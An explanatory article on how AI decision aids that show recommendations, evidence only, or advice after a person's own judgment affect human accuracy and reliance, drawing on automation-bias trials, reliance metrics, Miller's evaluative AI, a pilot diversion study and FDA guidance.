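# Showing or withholding AI recommendations: effects on independent human judgment

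## What a decision aid can show, and how its effect on judgment is measured

A decision aid gives a person information or advice but leaves the decision to them. Checklists and risk tables are old examples. Many newer aids use artificial intelligence (AI). Some use models trained for a single task, such as finding tumours on scans, and others use large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Designers must decide how much of the aid's conclusion the person sees, and when. An aid can show a doctor a recommendation, show only the facts, or withhold its conclusion until the doctor has reached one. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human-computer interaction disagree about which arrangement leads to the best decisions, and about how each affects a person's own ability to judge over the years.

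Much of the concern comes from experiments in which wrong advice misled trained people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. Half could consult unaltered diagnostic suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other half could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians with the unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with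 the planted errors, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They also named the right leading diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases against 76.1%. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice what these averages suggest. Both groups had AI, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice and doesn't show how the same physicians would have done alone.

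An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a much steeper fall. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested grade beside each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The "AI" was simulated, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

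### What the person sees

Suppose a doctor finds a small nodule on a chest scan and must choose between ordering a biopsy and scanning again in three months. With no aid, the doctor has the image and the patient's history. An aid that gives a prediction adds an estimate of what is true or will happen, such as a 30% chance that the nodule is cancer. The doctor and patient must still decide whether that chance justifies a biopsy, by weighing the risks of the procedure against those of a late diagnosis. A recommendation, or verdict, names an option, such as ordering the biopsy. It can come with an explanation, such as a note on the nodule's irregular edge or a heat map over the suspicious region. An evidence-only aid would list the irregular edge and the growth since last year's scan on one side, and the patient's youth and lack of smoking on the other, without naming a preferred option.

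Many studies use these words more loosely and call any AI output a recommendation. This is often harmless, because when a person only has to state what is true, such as whether a hotel review is fake, the prediction is already the answer. But a prediction differs from a recommendation in the biopsy case and in bail decisions, where researchers have tested the two separately.

Lai and Tan used hotel reviews to compare a range of displays. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe that experiment as a spectrum from full human agency towards full automation. At the human-agency end, participants saw nothing from the AI. Others saw only an explanation, such as highlighted words or similar reviews, without a label. The next displays showed the predicted label alone, then the label with an explanation, and finally the label with a statement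 of the AI's accuracy. Participants did better, and accepted more of the AI's labels, as the display included more information.

Each step on the spectrum has variants. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compares formats for explaining a model's diagnosis to a radiologist. After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested in a Radiological Society of North America news item, *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, that an aid could show the probability of each output, so that the reader would see how uncertain a grade is. Language models add further options. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with such models and found 17 recurring ways of dividing the work between person and machine. When they tried these on clinical cases, the role they assigned to the model could also change its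 output. A designer who replaces a verdict with a list of evidence may therefore change the content of the advice as well as its form.

### When the person sees it

A decision aid can show the doctor the same recommendation at different times. In an AI-first order, the recommendation appears with the scan. In a human-first order, the doctor records a judgment, then sees the recommendation and may revise. An aid can also show the recommendation only when the doctor asks for it. Required first answers, waiting times and request buttons are all forms of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that make a person think before using the advice.

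Some new systems give advice even earlier than the usual AI-first design. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a voice-based aid that produced suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. Advice at that stage can affect which questions a doctor asks next, and therefore what evidence the doctor gathers. A request button gives the doctor more control, but wrong advice still lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where they had that control.

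### Overreliance, underreliance and their causes

Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, as when a doctor orders a biopsy of a harmless nodule because the aid recommended it. Underreliance means rejecting the aid when it is right. Both terms describe behavior, and researchers usually distinguish them from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system but follow it anyway because she is short of time.

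Automation bias and anchoring are two explanations for the behaviour. Specialists in aviation safety first described automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them. It can lead a doctor to act on a wrong output, or to miss a second nodule because the system did not flag it. Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. The anchor is the AI's answer in an AI-first design, but it may be the doctor's own in a human-first design, in which case anchoring would cause underreliance on the AI.

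People usually hope that a decision aid will produce complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did not find this. They gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model, GPT-4, alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who lacked it. The natural interpretation is underreliance, meaning that physicians gave the model's correct answers too little weight, but some may instead never have gotten the right answer from the chatbot.

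### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves a person. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 40%. The weight is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5. If the doctor had moved only to 28%, the weight would be 0.2. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. If the doctor reacts against the prediction and drops to 10%, the weight is −0.25. If the doctor's first estimate was already 60%, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

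*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice from other people, and tend to move further towards advice from algorithms. In one study it cites, general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved an average of 54% of the way towards the AI's advice.

Whether these figures are good or bad depends on how accurate the advice is compared with the person's own estimate. A weight of 0.5 is about right if the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If the errors are still independent but the AI's are typically half the size of the doctor's, the best weight works out to 0.8, and a doctor who gives the advice a weight of 0.5 is underusing it. If the AI is poor, a weight of 0.5 would be harmful anchoring.

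In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, whether an AI aid appeared to help depended on the measure used. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1 averaged 0.51. The researchers also counted how often the experts crossed a clinically important threshold, the 25% of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 readings, an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side along with a mistaken AI. In 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. By that count the aid did slightly more harm than good. Yet the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Everyone did the unaided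 round first, so practice may explain part of the gain, and some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second look without any AI.

### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

When there are two options, the easiest thing to measure is how often the person agrees with the AI, but agreement can be high even if the person doesn't rely on the AI at all. Suppose a doctor and an AI each classify 90% of scans correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of scans even if the doctor never sees the AI's recommendations, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

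Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and set out eight possible outcomes for a case. Some researchers score a case using only the AI's advice and the person's final answer, while others also use the person's first answer.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Scored without the first answer | Scored with the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
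| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | cannot tell |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | cannot tell |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct reliance on the AI |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | cannot tell |
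| right | right | right | appropriate | cannot tell |

The top row matters most for reading older studies. If nobody recorded a doctor's first answer, a mistake the doctor would have made anyway is attributed to the AI. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) draws no conclusions about reliance from cases where the first answer already matches the advice.

Recording people's first answers makes their reliance on advice measurable, but it requires a human-first design, which is one of the arrangements under dispute. Of the 22 experiments, 20 had people decide before they saw the advice, and only four showed it at once (some did both). The results from the human-first design may not hold for people who see the advice immediately. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, so applying the results to experts also calls for caution.

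Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that counting any use of wrong advice as overreliance judges a decision by its outcome. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor has no sign that today's scan is an exception, following the AI is sensible even if it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often, and on what kinds of case, the human and the AI are each right.

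Suppose the doctor and the AI assess 100 scans separately. They agree on 60 and are right on 54 of these. They disagree on the other 40, and because there are only two options, one of them must be right each time. The AI is right in 18 of the 20 disagreements about very small nodules, but in only 6 of the 20 about scarred lungs. Always following the AI therefore gives 78 correct decisions, and always following the doctor gives 70. Guo and colleagues call the better of these scores, 78, the rational baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on small nodules and the doctor on scarred lungs, and gets 86 right, which is the rational benchmark. The difference of 8 correct decisions is the most that combining the two can add.

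Their measure of reliance is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's own)

The ideal level of reliance here is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Dr Khan also sides with the AI in 20 of the 40 cases, but spreads these evenly over small nodules and scarred lungs, and can expect 74 correct decisions, fewer than the AI alone. Dr Lind sides with the AI on every small nodule and half of the scarred lungs, a level of 75%, and can expect 82. By this definition only Dr Lind overrelies, yet Dr Lind is the better decision-maker. The framework calls Dr Lind's shortfall of 4 correct decisions reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. It calls Dr Khan's shortfall of 12 discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

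This distinction changes the interpretation of some well-known experiments. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they encouraged overreliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that always following it would have beaten their performance under every display, which left almost no room to show complementarity. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested and found no clear difference in accuracy between AI-first and human-first orders. Guo and colleagues found less reliance loss in the human-first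 order but slightly more discrimination loss.

The framework can measure reliance only when there is a recommendation to follow, so the reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment had to leave out the displays that showed an explanation without a label. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that chatbots raise the same difficulty. A language model may give arguments for both options and recommend neither, and a user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion. The researchers propose examining whether people reach the outcome they wanted. Likewise, when comparing an evidence-only aid with a verdict, the quality of the final decision is the measure that applies to both.

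### Less overreliance, lower accuracy

Final accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, and this can reverse the ranking of two designs. Suppose that under Design A, which shows the verdict at once, doctors decide correctly on 95% of scans when the AI is right and on 20% when it is wrong. Under Design B, which makes them work for the advice, the figures are 88% and 45%. Design B has cut overreliance sharply, at the price of some underreliance. If p is the share of scans on which the AI is right, then

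accuracy of A = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

accuracy of B = 0.88p + 0.45(1 − p)

Design B gains 25 points on each scan where the AI is wrong and loses 7 on each where it is right. The two designs score the same when p, the share of scans where the AI is right, is 25 / (25 + 7), or about 78%.

| AI is right on | Design A | Design B | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of scans | 65% | 71% | 60% |
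| 78% of scans | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| 95% of scans | 91% | 86% | 95% |

Design B scores six points higher than the other design with the weak AI and five points lower with the strong one, although even then it prevents overreliance far better. The last column shows that once the AI is right on more than 80% of scans, a doctor who always followed it would score higher than doctors using either design. These comparisons count all mistakes equally. If a missed cancer is much worse than a needless biopsy, the break-even point moves, in a direction that depends on which of the two mistakes the AI tends to make.

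Experiments that plant errors usually test a weak aid. The suggestions were right on half of the cases given to the misled group in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and on 70% of the 40 test mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. A design that curbs overreliance will tend to do well under these conditions but may do worse than other designs when the system is more accurate. Readers can partly correct for this by weighting people's accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice by how often the system actually in use is right and wrong. The correction is rough, because people who see an error once in fifty cases are probably less watchful than people who see one in three.

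The difficulty of the cases also matters. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians reached 15.9% on a subset of 302. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, Design B does better than Design A if its physicians are right on 45% of the cases the AI gets wrong, but physicians who solve about one complex case in six unaided are unlikely to do that well. If they were right on only 25% of those cases, and physicians in Design A were still right on 20%, Design B's overall accuracy would drop to 63%, below Design A's 65%.

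## The view that an aid should show evidence and leave out the verdict

Some researchers think that a decision aid should usually recommend nothing. The computer scientist Tim Miller makes the fullest case for this view in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He asks readers to imagine two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always recommends an option, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you the evidence for and against each option you bring up, and almost never offers an opinion. Most AI decision aids work like Bluster, but Miller wants those used for important decisions to work like Prudence, an approach he calls "evaluative AI".

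### Miller's argument

The argument starts from Miller's claim that people often ignore good recommendations because they distrust the system, or accept bad ones because they trust it too much. Early designers had assumed that people would consider a recommendation and follow it when it was sound. A doctor who sees only "order a biopsy" can judge that advice by her own expertise or by the system's overall accuracy, which is the same for every patient. Experts therefore tend to rely on themselves, and novices on the tool. Miller attributes many of the resulting mistakes to fixation, which means looking for evidence for one hypothesis without considering others.

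Adding an explanation doesn't solve this, in Miller's view, because the explanation supports the recommendation. An aid that recommends a biopsy might point to the nodule's irregular edge, and even explain why waiting three months is worse. It won't give the best case for waiting, so a doctor inclined to wait gets no help testing that idea. Miller cites experiments in which explanations left overreliance unchanged or increased it, and one in which explanations with no useful information still made people feel they understood. Miller makes a similar objection to cognitive forcing, and compares it to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion.

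The third premise is about how people decide. Miller draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, checks each against the evidence and provisionally accepts the one that fits best. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experts work much like this, using intuition to find a few likely options and then examining them one by one. Miller also cites Jenny Rudolph's research on trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

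Miller concludes that an aid should supply evidence for and against whichever hypotheses the person wants to examine. In a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the screen lists seven possible conditions and highlights the three that the system rates as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way, and the system never gives a diagnosis of its own.

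Miller limits the proposal to fairly infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Bluster may be better when time is short or little is at stake. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that many will dislike the extra work. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people told Miller they would prefer Bluster, but they were choosing between imaginary friends, which takes no effort.

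### How an aid can weigh the evidence

An evidence-only aid needs some way to decide what counts for a hypothesis and how strongly. One method, which Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted for explaining AI models, is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is

weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

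The fraction, known as the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Bayes' rule then gives the updated odds:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

Suppose 20% of nodules like the one on the doctor's scan are cancerous. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An irregular edge is four times as common in cancerous nodules as in harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The patient has never smoked, which is half as common among people with cancerous nodules as among those with harmless ones, so that ratio is 0.5. The base-2 logarithms of these three numbers are whole numbers, which makes them easy to add.

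| | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Running total | Odds | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | −2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Irregular edge | 4 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Never smoked | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 33% |

An evidence-only screen would show the irregular edge as evidence for cancer and the lack of smoking as weaker evidence against it. It would leave out the 33%, which is a prediction, and any mention of whether to order a biopsy.

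If the screen also leaves out the prior, the doctor can easily go wrong. Together, the two findings favour cancer by 2 to 1, so a doctor who forgot how rare cancer is among such nodules would put the chance at 67%, twice the correct figure. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore display the prior separately from the evidence. When they tested their tool on ten machine-learning practitioners, most used it successfully, but some struggled with the idea of a prior. Doctors with less statistical training might struggle more.

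Overlapping findings can also mislead. If the aid listed "irregular edge" and "spiky outline" separately, though both described the same feature, it would count a ratio of 4 twice and raise the chance of cancer from 20% to 80% instead of 50%. The full method avoids this by calculating each weight in light of the findings already counted. Simpler versions assume the findings are independent.

How strongly a finding supports one diagnosis also depends on the alternative diagnosis. If fever occurs in 80% of flu cases, 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of colds, it strongly favours flu over a cold but doesn't help to choose between flu and pneumonia. When there are many possible diagnoses, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ruling them out in stages, for example by first comparing viral with bacterial diseases and then comparing particular viruses. Someone still has to choose the comparisons,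 and that choice affects which evidence looks important.

### Helping pilots before an emergency

An aid can also support a decision before anyone knows the decision will be needed. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) designed such an aid for pilots who must divert to another airport. They wanted pilots to reason forward from the situation to a decision, instead of starting with a recommended airport and working backward to see whether it was acceptable.

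During normal flight, their system showed a table of nearby airports and marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. Pilots could use it to prepare a plan in case something went wrong. In an emergency, the system adjusted these hints, for example by marking a crosswind that would matter only after an engine failure. It never recommended an airport. The researchers compared this version with three others. One recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another gave the hints during normal flight and the recommendations in the emergency. The last showed the table without hints or recommendations, and only in an emergency.

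Thirty-two professional pilots, eight for each version, flew three scenarios in a simulator. In the third, Hamburg airport had closed and the system favoured nearby Hanover, but it had no data on air traffic. Other flights bound for Hamburg were also heading for Hanover, which was running out of room. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the other traffic.

| Version | Pilots who fell into the trap |
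|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. The groups were too small to show whether hints were safer than recommendations. The trap was also a single case, which the researchers had built around a gap in the system's knowledge. Still, the result for hints casts some doubt on the idea that removing the recommendation removes its influence. The system had marked the slightly wet runway at Berlin, a good alternative, in red. Many pilots considered the runway safe but found the colour hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

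The hints did not slow pilots down, although the researchers had expected them to. In a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with only recommendations, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Many had already picked an airport during normal flight, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Preparation helped less when an engine failed, because pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine and the aircraft had moved by the time they chose an airport.

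In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was seeing so much information in one place. All accepted the hints, but they disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an aid should address the hardest part of a decision. For these pilots that was gathering the facts, but in medical diagnosis it may be comparing hypotheses, as Miller proposes.

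### Turning explanations into questions

An aid can also withhold its conclusion by asking a question. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with about 200 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. An example is the argument that a man fell ill after moving house, so the move made him ill. A conventional aid would call the argument invalid and explain that one event can follow another without being caused by it. A questioning aid would ask whether an illness that follows a move must result from it, and leave the person to answer.

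People who received questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who received conventional explanations or no help. But extra doubt helps when a statement is flawed, so if the questions also made people doubt sound arguments, this gain would overstate the benefit. A pointed question can also reveal the answer. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design example based partly on this experiment, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users.

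### Lists and single recommendations in US guidance

US regulators have used a similar argument to decide which medical software to oversee. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision aids for health professionals from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, an aid must meet four criteria, one of which is that it supports professionals or gives them recommendations. In guidance from September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted this criterion to exclude software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment. Software that gives a list of options could qualify, even if it ranked them. The agency reasoned that automation bias may be more likely with a single output, because users are more likely to accept it without considering other information. It cited a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings about decisions under time pressure. The FDA also treated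 a risk score as a single output, so its guidance did not distinguish predictions from recommendations.

Critics objected that a list of options can mislead when one answer is clearly best. The law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports the complaint that developers had to create artificial choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single course of action.

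The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. A single specific output still fails the criterion, according to the agency's slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An aid may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. A score for the long-term risk of heart disease also qualifies, but a score for the next 24 hours does not, because the doctor may not have time to check its basis. The new text, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), keeps the warning about urgent decisions but omits the earlier statement that a single output may make automation bias more likely.

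The change does not affect software that analyses medical images, which remains a device whether it shows a verdict, a list or only evidence, so the aid for lung nodules would not be exempt. The guidance had made single recommendations a reason for regulation but had never prohibited them.

### How well the premises hold

The claim that people follow recommendations blindly is too strong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who assessed claims with an AI's help followed its advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and more often when it was confident, so they weren't accepting everything. This does not refute Miller, since even people who ignored an AI would agree with it more often when it was right.

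The second premise describes many current explanations well, but an aid can recommend an option and explain it less one-sidedly. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of how the AI's reasoning differed from a person's likely answer. These explanations improved people's own skill more than ordinary ones did, without reducing accuracy. Some participants in the 2026 experiment also used explanations to find mistakes in the AI's logic. The problem may therefore lie partly in how designers write explanations, which they could change without removing the recommendation.

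The third premise depends on the time available. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when the passenger had a heart attack, most pilots looked only at the first airport in the table and checked that it was suitable. When Hamburg closed and there was no hurry, most came up with their own options. This fits the limits Miller places on the proposal, but it also means evaluative AI would suit only some decisions in a cockpit or an emergency department.

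### When evidence amounts to a verdict

If all the evidence shown points the same way, leaving out the conclusion may make little difference. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, and showed some of them the weight of evidence for each price band without the AI's prediction. The three bands were equally common in the data, so the band with the highest total weight of evidence was always the one the AI would have predicted. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high", and every participant chose "medium", although the correct answer was "high".

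Showing only the evidence differs more from giving a verdict when the case is close. A bare recommendation looks the same whether the AI's best option is far ahead or barely ahead, whereas a list of the evidence shows when both sides have good arguments. A recommendation with a stated confidence level could also convey some of this.

Evidence about what is true also does not settle what to do. An aid that withholds its recommendation leaves the choice about a biopsy to the doctor and patient but gives them little help in making it. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI, like the other designs he compares it with, does not help people work out what matters to those affected.

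The system also influences the person by selecting which hypotheses to show. Miller wants the person to control which ones to explore, but the skin-lesion mock-up first narrows seven conditions to three. Miller suggests that an aid could highlight every option that is nearly as probable as the most likely one. If the cutoff is 20 percentage points and the three leading diagnoses have probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, the aid highlights two. If the probabilities are 90%, 6% and 4%, it highlights only one, which in effect shows the doctor the AI's answer.

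Leaving the choice entirely to the doctor has the opposite weakness. A doctor who never thinks of tuberculosis will not ask for the evidence for it, however strong it is. As one remedy, Miller proposes that the aid wait until the doctor has chosen an answer, then show its own most likely answers only if its assessment differs strongly enough from the doctor's. That would catch some missed diagnoses, but it would also reintroduce the AI's conclusion later in the process.

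## The view that people should decide first and see the recommendation afterwards

Miller's remedy for a missed diagnosis was an aid that shows its answer only after the doctor has chosen one. Other researchers would make this order the standard design. If the AI has detected signs of tuberculosis that the doctor never considered, she still finds out in time, but she has already formed her own judgment and can use the recommendation to correct it rather than replace it.

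In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a strict version of this design for accountants. It would hide the AI's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. The accountant would then check the output against its sources and sign a conclusion explaining which advice they accepted or rejected. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested whether accountants make better judgments this way.

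Supporters of deciding first have two separate reasons. The first is that early advice can distort how a person examines a case, an effect called anchoring. The second is statistical independence, since two judgments with separate errors contain more information than one judgment repeated.

### Anchoring and the search for evidence

An early answer can end the search for evidence too soon. *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* describes two versions of this error in medicine. In premature closure, a doctor clings to an early diagnosis without considering all the important signs. In search satisficing, the doctor stops looking after finding a diagnosis. If an AI recommends a biopsy, the doctor may notice the nodule's irregular edge and stop there, without asking whether the patient has recently had a lung infection. A doctor who must decide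 before seeing the recommendation looks for such evidence without an AI answer to confirm.

An early leaning can also change how people interpret the evidence they see. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes an experiment in which Carlson and Russo gave 248 students the papers from a mock civil or criminal case. As they read, the students noted which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they favoured. Although a video had warned them against hasty conclusions, 75% showed some distortion towards the side they were leaning to. The students had formed these leanings themselves, however, so a doctor's own first impression could distort her reading of the AI's advice in the same way.

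Starting from someone else's answer is not always a mistake. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, points out that anchoring produces bias when the anchor is weak or people adjust too little. An accurate AI provides a strong anchor, so the case for avoiding that anchor is best when the AI is often wrong or the doctor knows something the AI does not.

### Why independent judgments are worth more

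Suppose a nodule is 12 mm wide, and the doctor and the AI are each equally likely to measure it as 10 mm or 14 mm. If their errors are independent, they err in opposite directions half the time, and the average of their measurements is exactly right. The other half of the time they err in the same direction, and the average is off by 2 mm. Averaging therefore reduces the expected error from 2 mm to 1 mm. The gain is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes.

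| Both err in the same direction | Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 1 mm | 2 |
| 80% of the time | 0.6 | 1.6 mm | 1.25 |
| Always | 1 | 2 mm | 1 |

The last column uses a formula by Clemen and Winkler, which Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, reproduce. For J equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

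equivalent number of independent judges = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

With two judges and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 2 / 1.6, or 1.25, so the second opinion adds only a quarter of what a fully independent one would.

Correlations this high are common among human experts. Broomell and Budescu cite an average of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast *Time* magazine's advertising pages, and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Part of the correlation may arise because accurate judgments are all close to the truth and therefore to each other, so the errors alone could be less correlated. But experts also share training, methods and data. Deciding first prevents the doctor from copying the AI, but it can't remove mistakes that the AI learned from doctors.

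For yes-or-no decisions, agreement is more informative when the two judgments are independent. If a doctor and an AI are each right on 90% of scans and judge them independently, the answers they share are right 99% of the time, and they disagree on 18% of scans, which need a second look. If the doctor copies the AI, they agree on every scan but are still right on only 90%, and no disagreement flags the errors. This agreement can be falsely reassuring. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, note that advice from sources with dependent errors is usually less accurate but shows more consensus.

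Seeing the AI's answer first does not always make the doctor's answer worse. Suppose a doctor would have said 10 mm alone, but says 12 mm after seeing the AI's measurement of 14 mm. The doctor's figure is already the average of 10 and 14. If a colleague mistakes it for a separate opinion and averages it with the AI's figure, the result is 13 mm, which gives the AI three-quarters of the weight.

The example also assumes that the doctor and the AI are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and the AI's are half as large as the doctor's, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.8. The combined estimate then has a typical error 11% smaller than the AI's alone, while a simple average has one 12% larger. An independent judgment from the less accurate party is still useful, but only if the person weights it correctly afterwards.

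### Experiments with human advisers

Psychologists studied the order of advice long before current AI systems. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared people who saw advice before or after forming a view. Their "judge-adviser system", in which an adviser offers an opinion and a judge makes the final decision, became the standard set-up for such research. In the usual version, the judge gives an estimate both before and after seeing the advice.

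Twenty years later, *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reported five studies that compared the two orders directly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one in which 605 people guessed a person's age from a photograph. Half received advice before they saw the photograph, and the others guessed first and could revise their guess after seeing the advice. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was probably better than most individual guesses. People who saw it first had less confidence in it and tended to choose a number slightly above or below it, which Rader and colleagues call "pushing away". They used the advice as a starting point, but adjusting it made their guesses less accurate than accepting it would have.

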